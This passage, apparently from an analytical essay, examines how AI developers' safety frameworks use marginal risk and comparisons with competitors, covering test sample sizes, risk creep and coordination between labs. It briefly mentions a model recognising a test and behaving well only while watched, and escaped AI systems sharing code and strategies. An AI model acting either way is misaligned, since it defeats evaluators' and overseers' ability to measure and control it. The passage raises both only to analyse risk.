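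*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that trials of dangerous uplift give avoiding missed effects priority over avoiding false alarms, the reverse of what behavioural scientists usually do. Researchers would decide on the smallest effect that matters for safety, then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. For a rise from 20% to 25%, that means about 1,800 people in each group. If the result is not significant, they would run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a limit set in advance. Raman and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the upper end of the confidence interval must lie below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger sample. In the invented trial, even if both groups did equally well, each would need almost 500 people before the upper end fell below 5 points.

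These methods would stop a developer from treating weak evidence as reassurance, but they can't prevent risk creep on their own. A perfectly run equivalence test might show that a new model adds less than 5 points, and the next test might show the same for the next model. The total increase could then exceed 5 points even though each release stayed within the tolerance.

Automated tests can include far more trials than studies with human participants, but they have the same problem when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a developer can learn when a model gives no harmful answers in a test. If the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of what they were. AdvBench, a public test with 520 prompts, is therefore large enough for that comparison. If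 the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 prompts only cuts the odds of the higher rate to 0.77 of what they were, which is little better than no evidence.

Suppose that four successive models give harmful answers to 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.08% of such prompts. There is about a 46% chance that all four get a clean result on 520 prompts, even though the last gives harmful answers eight times as often as the first. Kaur argues that such tests still give good evidence about common harms. For rare harms, a more discriminating method helps more than extra prompts. If a skilled attack works on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model but only 10% against a safe one, a single failed attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. All these figures assume that the trials are roughly independent, which would not be true if a model recognised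 the test and behaved well throughout.

### When risk does not creep

Risk creep follows from the rule only if the permitted increases actually happen and nothing offsets them. Several things could.

Safeguards might improve enough to offset growing capabilities, but over many releases the improvement needed is large. Suppose each release would be 20% more dangerous than the last without safeguards, and 10% of misuse attempts get past the safeguards at the start. To keep risk constant through 18 releases, the developer would have to cut that share to about 0.4%. Checking the lower rate would take about 27 times as many tests, because by Kaur's formula the number needed is inversely proportional to the rate. In February 2025 Raman and colleagues judged virtually all safeguards to be inadequate or unreliable, and recommended setting some thresholds without taking safeguards into account. Better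 safeguards on a new model also don't reduce the risk from older models that remain available with weaker ones.

The increases might shrink from one release to the next. If the first release adds 0.05 percentage points and each later one adds 80% as much as the one before, the total increase can never exceed 0.25 points. The total has a limit only if the increases shrink fast enough. If release n adds 0.05/n points, each increase is smaller than the last, but the total grows without limit. Even then, the risk would take about 37 million releases to climb from 0.10% to 1.00%, so in practice almost any steady shrinkage would be enough to contain the risk.

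For some dangers, the increases could plausibly shrink from one release to the next. Once a model gives an attacker all the help that advice can give, better advice adds little, because the remaining obstacles are materials, equipment and manual skill. The risk could then level off, though possibly at a high level. This reasoning would not apply to a model that removed those obstacles, for example by operating laboratory equipment. A developer would need evidence that the danger itself had levelled off, and not just the scores on a saturated test.

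Society's defences might improve between releases. If the improvements removed 0.03 points of risk each time, each release in the main example would add only 0.02 points on balance, and the risk would reach 0.46% after three years instead of 1.00%. If they removed 0.05 points, they would cancel the increase. Defences can improve faster against some dangers than others. Raman and colleagues note that new physical defences against biological or chemical attacks are often slower, harder and more expensive than software patches against cyberattacks. They suggest that a firm limit may therefore be appropriate earlier for biological and chemical attacks, while a more adaptive approach could make sense for cyberattacks.

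Finally, the new model might replace a riskier one. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of situation in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), where they compare an AI system with the process it would take over. In their example, an organisation that evaluates bids for contracts considers replacing one of two human evaluators with an AI system. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower with the AI–human pair than with two humans. A difference of one decision in 500 is better evidence that the new pair is no worse than that it is safer, and evaluators can also be consistently wrong. But the comparison is still the right one, because the new arrangement would replace the old one, so the change in total risk is the difference between their risks.

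A new AI model often doesn't replace the older one, which may stay in use or, if its weights are open, in circulation. Even when it does, replacement prevents risk creep only if the new model is at least as safe as the old one. New drugs often replace older ones, but care can still decline if each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Medical researchers call this "biocreep", and *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes it as a procession of ever-worsening care.

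All four conditions concern the whole world and not just the model under review, so they are hard for one company to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as an unsolved problem how developers should account for the way risk accumulates across the industry.

### The level of risk and the chance of harm over time

Even a constant annual risk adds up over time. If the risk of the catastrophe stays at 0.10% a year, the chance that it happens at least once is about 1% over ten years and about 9.5% over a hundred. This is not risk creep, because the danger in any given year is the same.

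Risk creep raises the annual risk, and people are exposed to the higher risk for as long as it lasts. In the main example, the chance of a catastrophe during the three years of releases is about 1.7%, compared with 0.3% if the annual risk had stayed at 0.10%. Most of the harm may come after the releases stop. If the developer stops after release 18 and the annual risk stays at 1.00%, the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years is about 9.6%, almost the same as over a hundred years at the original level. With the fixed baseline, which holds the annual risk at 0.40%, the chance over those ten years is about 3.9%.

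The annual risk therefore has to fall over time to limit the chance of harm over an indefinite future. Capping it at a fixed level is not enough. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of a catastrophe would stay below 2% over any period.

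## What developers' safety frameworks say about comparison

Developers' own rules on comparison are much looser than the ones in these examples. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models. None of the clauses they quote gives a figure for how much added risk is acceptable. Some developers use the comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, while others use it to decide whether they may weaken the safeguards on a model that is already considered that dangerous.

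### Anthropic's policies from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by their risk of causing a catastrophe, by which it meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It measured that risk against a baseline without other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could move a model to a lower level with weaker safeguards if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not if other companies' language models had spread the information. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

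This baseline could change, but not because of AI. A model's measured risk would have been lower if a hazardous method had already been printed in a textbook, but not if the method had been available only from a competitor's chatbot.

The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with government authorities.

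Some early critics wanted companies to quantify their risk thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued that companies should define thresholds as an amount of risk above a given baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. IAPS called this absolute risk, but it is marginal risk, stated as an amount over a fixed baseline.

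In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a broader one, which is also in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The exception applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic requires, and so poses "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

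The new wording was less strict in two ways. In 2023 Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments, but now it could act without consulting one as long as it also lobbied for regulation. It also did not have to show that its own contribution to the risk would be small, because this was already assumed in the footnote. The footnote is in the passage on how Anthropic changes its policy, so lowering the safeguards would presumably have needed the board of directors' approval.

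Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic used a fixed baseline for one capability threshold, which covered models that could help people with a basic scientific education produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what such people could do with the model, given funding and up to a year, with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Because the baseline was fixed, a competitor's model could not keep an Anthropic model below the threshold, but under the footnote it could lead Anthropic to weaken the safeguards the threshold required.

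Anthropic also used a comparison to decide which models needed a full assessment. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. That meant at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth model after a full assessment would have about five times as much as the assessed model, and would therefore need its own assessment. A developer could not have avoided this check by splitting a large jump into small ones, as it can with a limit on the added risk of each release.

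### OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not use competitors' models as a baseline. The second, from April 2025, has a section titled "marginal risk" on the possibility that another developer's system reaches the capability levels OpenAI calls High or Critical without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise "the baseline risk of severe harm" in the world and limit how far OpenAI's safeguards can reduce that risk.

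OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires, under several conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred. Anthropic's footnote was looser on this point, since a competitor only had to be on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI may adjust safeguards only in the capability area concerned, so it may not relax its protection against cyberattacks because a competitor has weak protection against biological misuse.

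The next condition requires OpenAI to judge that weaker safeguards would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Anthropic's footnote assumed the increase would be small, while OpenAI has to assess it. The baseline includes the competitor's existing system, so it changes whenever a competitor does something more dangerous. OpenAI does not define a meaningful increase or set a limit on overall risk, so the condition seems to allow an increase of unspecified size.

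OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. Better safeguards than a competitor's do not guarantee that the added risk is small. If OpenAI's filters missed 2% of dangerous requests and the competitor's missed 3%, but OpenAI received ten times as many, more dangerous requests would get through at OpenAI. The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor therefore sets only a minimum, which falls if the competitor's safeguards get worse.

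### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Companies revise these documents often, and this section describes them as of October 2025. Google DeepMind's first framework had no such comparison. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower comparison for security, meaning protection of a model's weights against theft. Google DeepMind may adjust the recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security, because it reasons that stronger security would then have limited marginal benefit. It may also adjust the level if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

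The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open models when deciding on security measures. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether companies may use this comparison when deciding on other safeguards.

Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in its capability threshold. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta explains as one that "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other. Anthropic's 2023 baseline avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies its definition in practice.

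Microsoft, also in February 2025, wrote that it considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over available tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". This baseline changes as new open-weights models are released. Microsoft uses the comparison to help decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level. Amazon's framework of the same month sets thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks that depend on "material uplift" over public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". The example suggests a baseline without AI, but "existing tools" could include other companies' models. Amazon could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which reading it uses.

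| Developer and date of framework | What the developer compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A developer past a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer with a High or Critical system and no comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires in that capability area |
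| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Protection against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Whether the model reaches a threshold |

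Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained in their frameworks why they compare themselves with competitors.

### Anthropic's new approach in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the old policy as a commitment to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic no longer makes that commitment. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version.

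Anthropic's description makes the old commitment sound firmer than it was because it leaves out the 2024 footnote. Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and point out that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits on its own to maintain at least its current safeguards, which include automated filters, controls on trusted users' access and measures against theft. For the most advanced models, it recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to resist theft by states, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

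Anthropic's recommendations are partly about marginal risk. One is that developers should make a strong argument that people who use or steal their models will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic does not specify the baseline, so the recommendation could limit the total risk a developer adds or only the increase from each release.

Version 3.0 also left the 2023 baseline out of both thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has since restored it, but only for novel weapons.

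### The rules for relying on marginal risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must still analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. However, it no longer promises to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level.

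Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own marginal contribution is "relatively limited" given other developers' models. Without this commitment, a company could truthfully report that it added little risk and never mention that the total risk was very high.

Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. The report must then cover four more topics:

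1. how the capabilities and safeguards of Anthropic's current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors
2. how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
3. any benefits of keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier, including benefits for safety research and policy
4. what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation

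Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic could withdraw its own earlier models, so their risk is avoidable and arguably does not belong in the baseline. Excluding it would prevent the company from using each release to excuse the next. The policy is not explicit on this point, however, and a competitor's models would still raise the baseline.

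None of the four topics requires Anthropic to state how much risk it adds or has added through earlier decisions. Anthropic must describe how its safeguards have changed since the previous report and what that means for the overall risk, but this covers only the period between the two reports. To see whether small increases have accumulated, a reader would have to compare the absolute risk assessments in successive reports.

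Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a risk report. If a marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's policy, must also explicitly approve the report. The four extra topics apply under a lower standard, when the decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. Anthropic could therefore publish a marginal risk analysis without the board's approval if it judged the analysis's role to be minor. The policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the responsible scaling officer, who also normally approves the report.

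Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. But the approval requirement refers to the risk report, so it is unclear whether the board and trust would have to approve such a release in advance.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The trust can also request a review of any report. Relying on marginal risk does not trigger one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements with it.

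### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has added three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

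The second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.

The third concerns individual safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

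In the remaining situation, a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead. Neither commitment to delay applies, and Anthropic may argue that its marginal risk is small. The absolute risk is also likely to be greatest in this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model can reach the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help.

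The two baselines can give different answers. Anthropic measures progress in multiples, so if the baseline is ninefold improvement a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold improvement a year, or two years' progress in one. Suppose the fastest sustained progress without AI's help was ninefold a year, but progress without AI would now have slowed to threefold. If AI keeps progress at ninefold, the pace is twice what it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that a case like this does not reach the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration.

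On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

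The announcement does not establish whether the commitments to delay now apply. The commitments concern a single highly capable model, but a change in the pace of progress across many models can also meet the threshold. Zinner adds that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. Even if such a model is imminent, each commitment also depends on evidence about competitors.

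### The dispute over the change

Anthropic mainly justifies the new approach by what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, so if a careful one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the field. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

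Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which might have misled the public about the risk.

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the new policy. They still think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that reporting a high risk would cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without adding anything in return.

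Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the many people who believed the old commitment was binding. Some of them now trust the company's promises less. The new arrangements also depend heavily on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

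On balance, they came to favour the change. They think Anthropic's alternatives were to keep its commitment and fall behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to describe its marginal risk as small even when it wasn't. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place, and the new reports cover some models it uses only internally.

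The argument is reasonable, but it leaves out a fourth option, which was to keep the old commitment and attach conditions to the escape clause, as OpenAI did. The new policy makes a marginal risk analysis more burdensome, with the four topics and the board's approval. But Anthropic still has an incentive to call the marginal risk small, because the analysis can help justify a decision to go ahead.

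The most consequential change may be in what happens when Anthropic cannot tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about competitors therefore leaves the weaker safeguards in place under the new policy, whereas it left the strong ones in place under the old policy. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

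Later events have answered part of the criticism. Williams and Freund had argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In November 2026, its chief executive proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development. He argued for slowing development but called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

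Anthropic also paused without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This weakens the claim that only a formal commitment could make Anthropic pause. But the decision does not show that either commitment to delay had come into force, because the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it chooses, and a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

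### Whether any developer has used such a clause

No developer appears to have formally invoked a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards because of a competitor. Anthropic (2026) records no use of its escape clause in the online history of its safety policy, which runs to May 2026. In February and July 2026, the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had "not yet arisen".

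The lack of any announcement suggests that OpenAI has not used its clause, because it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which make the comparison as part of their ordinary assessment of a model and have no separate clause to invoke. If Microsoft decided that a model fell below a threshold because open-weight models already offered the same help, it would never have to consider weakening its safeguards, and outsiders might see only that the model had passed.

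## When a competitor's model is the baseline

A developer that weakens its safeguards because of a competitor is arguing that they prevent little harm when the competitor's model lacks them. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, but only one has strong safeguards against helping people build biological weapons. An attacker whom the careful company turns away can use the other model instead. The careful company may therefore prevent hardly any attacks, even though it pays for filters and monitoring and turns away some legitimate scientists.

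Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its September 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Strict safeguards could even do harm if they drove customers to a less careful company. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers may worry about losing ground to competitors, although no framework mentions this concern. They also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company with strong safeguards will be better prepared for regulation.

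The argument is sound if the competitor's model makes the careful company's safeguards redundant, which depends on the kind of harm.

### Deliberate misuse

For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without raising the total risk. Attackers must know about the competitor's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. This assumes that the two models are equally capable.

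Attackers may not know which model is riskiest, because information about dangerous capabilities is often not public. Some will use the most famous model. If its developer weakens the safeguards, these attackers become more likely to succeed, even though a riskier model was already available.

Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but harder when the alternative is an open-weight model that attackers must run themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer, notes that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify. The risk from them is therefore concentrated among well-resourced groups. However, one such group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which would make switching easier for everyone else.

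The last condition is the least likely to hold. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could do more harm with two 2024 models together than with either alone, even when each was safe by itself. A second risky model can therefore add risk even when a competitor's risky model is already available. The finding also weakens the case for strict safeguards, because an attacker may need only harmless-looking help from the well-protected model.

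In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year attempt an attack with help from AI. Each has a 5% chance of success using the competitor's weakly protected model and a 1% chance using the careful company's model. If the careful company lowered its safeguards to the competitor's level, attackers using its model would also have a 5% chance.

| Situation | Expected successes if the company keeps strict safeguards | If it weakens them | Increase |
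|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 know of the competitor's model and can switch to it | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 40 of the 100 don't know of it or can't switch | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| All 100 can switch, and two weakly protected models together give a 7% chance | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 can't switch, and the other 60 can combine the models | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

The company's argument is correct only in the first row. If 40 attackers can't switch, weaker safeguards increase the number of successful attacks by almost half.

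### Judging a competitor's safeguards

To use the argument honestly, a company has to show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would make no meaningful difference. Williams and colleagues found that the safety frameworks do not explain how companies would show any of this.

Developers struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, they often have only public documents, which may exaggerate its performance or describe tests they cannot compare with their own. Safeguards are even harder to judge, because a competitor may keep them confidential and some do not visibly affect how a model behaves. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is not evidence of weak protection.

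If a company is 80% confident in each of the three judgements, and the judgements are independent, it should be only about 51% confident that all three are right.

Having several competitors makes a mistake more likely, because one with weak safeguards is enough to justify a change. Suppose a company has five competitors, all with safeguards as good as its own, and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging any one of them to be weaker. It then has about a 41% chance of making that mistake with at least one of them. Williams and colleagues expect bias to make errors worse, since a company under commercial pressure may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

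Companies could reduce these errors by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in one joint evaluation. They can judge the safeguards of open-weight models with more confidence, because anyone can download and test those models. But open-weight models may also be the hardest for an unskilled attacker to use.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the people who suffer them did not seek out the riskiest model. Suppose a competitor has 10 million users and seriously harms 3 in every million of them a year, for example through bad medical advice. A more careful company has 100 million users and harms 1 in every million. Together they harm 130 people a year. If the careful company lets its rate rise to the competitor's, the total becomes 330, so 200 more people are harmed even though the company's model is no riskier than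 the competitor's.

Users who leave because of strict safeguards complicate this only a little. If the careful company could keep all its users by relaxing its safeguards partway, to a rate of 2 per million, the total would be 230. Strict safeguards would lead to a higher total only if they drove more than half of the company's users to the competitor.

Williams and colleagues think that structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow as companies release more risky models.

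Each additional system creates another chance of losing control, unless it has the same flaws as the existing ones. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, and could become harder to control than any one of them.

David Scott Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, compares this situation with laboratory accidents in *marginal risk is bs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. In his example, a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous has security so poor that there is a 1% chance each month of it starting a pandemic. Its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

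One laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and if two such laboratories are independent, the chance that at least one of them will is about 21%. The second laboratory nearly doubles the risk, so a correct estimate of its marginal risk would already count against that laboratory.

Williams and colleagues mention that people in biosecurity do sometimes judge risk by what others are already doing. If several laboratories already work with a virus, reviewers may decide that one more adds relatively little risk compared with work on a new pathogen. But these laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

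### When each company's risk is redundant

Even if a competitor's model makes a company's safeguards redundant today, the two companies may share responsibility for the result. In the first row of the misuse example, both could have weak safeguards, and 5 attacks a year would succeed. If either company tightened its safeguards alone, all the attackers would use the other model and 5 attacks would still succeed, so each company could truthfully report that its weak safeguards add no risk. But if both tightened their safeguards, only 1 attack would succeed. The 4 attacks they could prevent together would not appear in either company's marginal risk.

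A harm is *overdetermined* when it has more than one sufficient cause. Courts have dealt with such cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because accepting this argument would let all of them escape liability. Williams and colleagues think that AI companies could face similar claims, though they do not offer a full legal analysis. A company that had recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and then weakened them would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

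The discussion below Krueger's post concerns overdetermined harm on the largest scale. Krueger had argued that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total, which is too small a reduction to make a risk of human extinction acceptable. A commenter replied that it could be far smaller, and gave the calculation described earlier, in which a third developer raises the risk of catastrophe only from 86.4% to 89.28%. With n developers:

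risk of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one developer builds a system that could kill everyone, and 0.9 is the chance that the first such system is unsafe. The third developer adds about a thirtieth of the total instead of a third. The commenter applies the 0.9 only once, assuming the first system settles the outcome and a safe one would largely prevent later dangerous ones. If every system had to be safe on its own, the third developer would add about 5.6 percentage points, which is still a small share.

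Krueger agreed that his estimate was too simple, but pointed out that it works better when the risk is smaller. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building such a system, the risk would be about 1.8% with two developers and 2.7% with three, and the third developer would account for almost exactly a third of the total. So if the developers' chances are independent, one company's contribution becomes negligible only when the others have already made catastrophe very likely, and a company that defends itself by calling its contribution negligible is admitting that the absolute risk is enormous.

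Krueger also noted that the risks are correlated because developers use similar technology, so the second and third developers might add almost nothing to the total risk, even if that total is small. To rely on this argument, a company would have to show that its model has the same flaws as its competitors' models and no others.

### What the calculation implies about coordination

On the same figures, stopping reduces the risk far more when several developers do it together. If one of the three stops, the risk falls by 2.88 points. If a second also stops, it falls by another 14.4 points, and if the third stops, it falls by the remaining 72. A company that considers only its own decision will conclude that stopping is almost pointless, although an agreement among all three to stop would remove the whole risk.

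Whether such an agreement would last depends on how much added risk each developer would accept for the rewards of success. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points. A developer will then race if the other two are racing, because it adds only 2.88 points, but will stay out if they have stopped, because it would add 72. If all three are racing, or all three are holding back, no developer wants to change course alone, so both outcomes are stable. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. The main obstacle to restraint is that each developer has to trust the other two to hold back as well.

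If each developer would accept 80 points, it would race whatever the others did. This is closer to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would do better under a joint agreement but each has a reason to break it, so the agreement needs enforcement. Krueger suggested that when a single project is dangerous enough, its developer has good reason not to start it, which makes the problem more like a stag hunt.

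*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result using an economic model of two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. A perpetual race is sustainable when that risk is low but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities from each other. A company that can't see whether the others have slowed down has to guess which of the two stable outcomes it is in.

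In a stag hunt, where each developer benefits from being careful only if the others are careful too, a commitment that depends on what competitors do is a better fit than a promise to stop alone. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is one example, although it allows the company to continue while others are careless.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by its small marginal risk, and that developers build it because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good future. The calculation can include such an improvement. If the third developer's system had only a 50% chance of being unsafe, and all three developers were equally likely to finish first, the risk would be about 76%, ten points lower than with two developers. The third developer would reduce the risk as long as its system was less than about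 81% likely to be unsafe.

This is a reasonable case for a careful company to take part, but the company undermines it by lowering its safeguards towards those of less careful competitors. The calculation also leaves out how a newcomer affects everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and others, who find that the industry shifts towards speed when its resources are divided among more firms. More participants may also make an agreement harder to reach. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard, not any one person's reasons for their work. He thinks accepting it makes unacceptable risks look reasonable.

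### Open-weight models as the baseline

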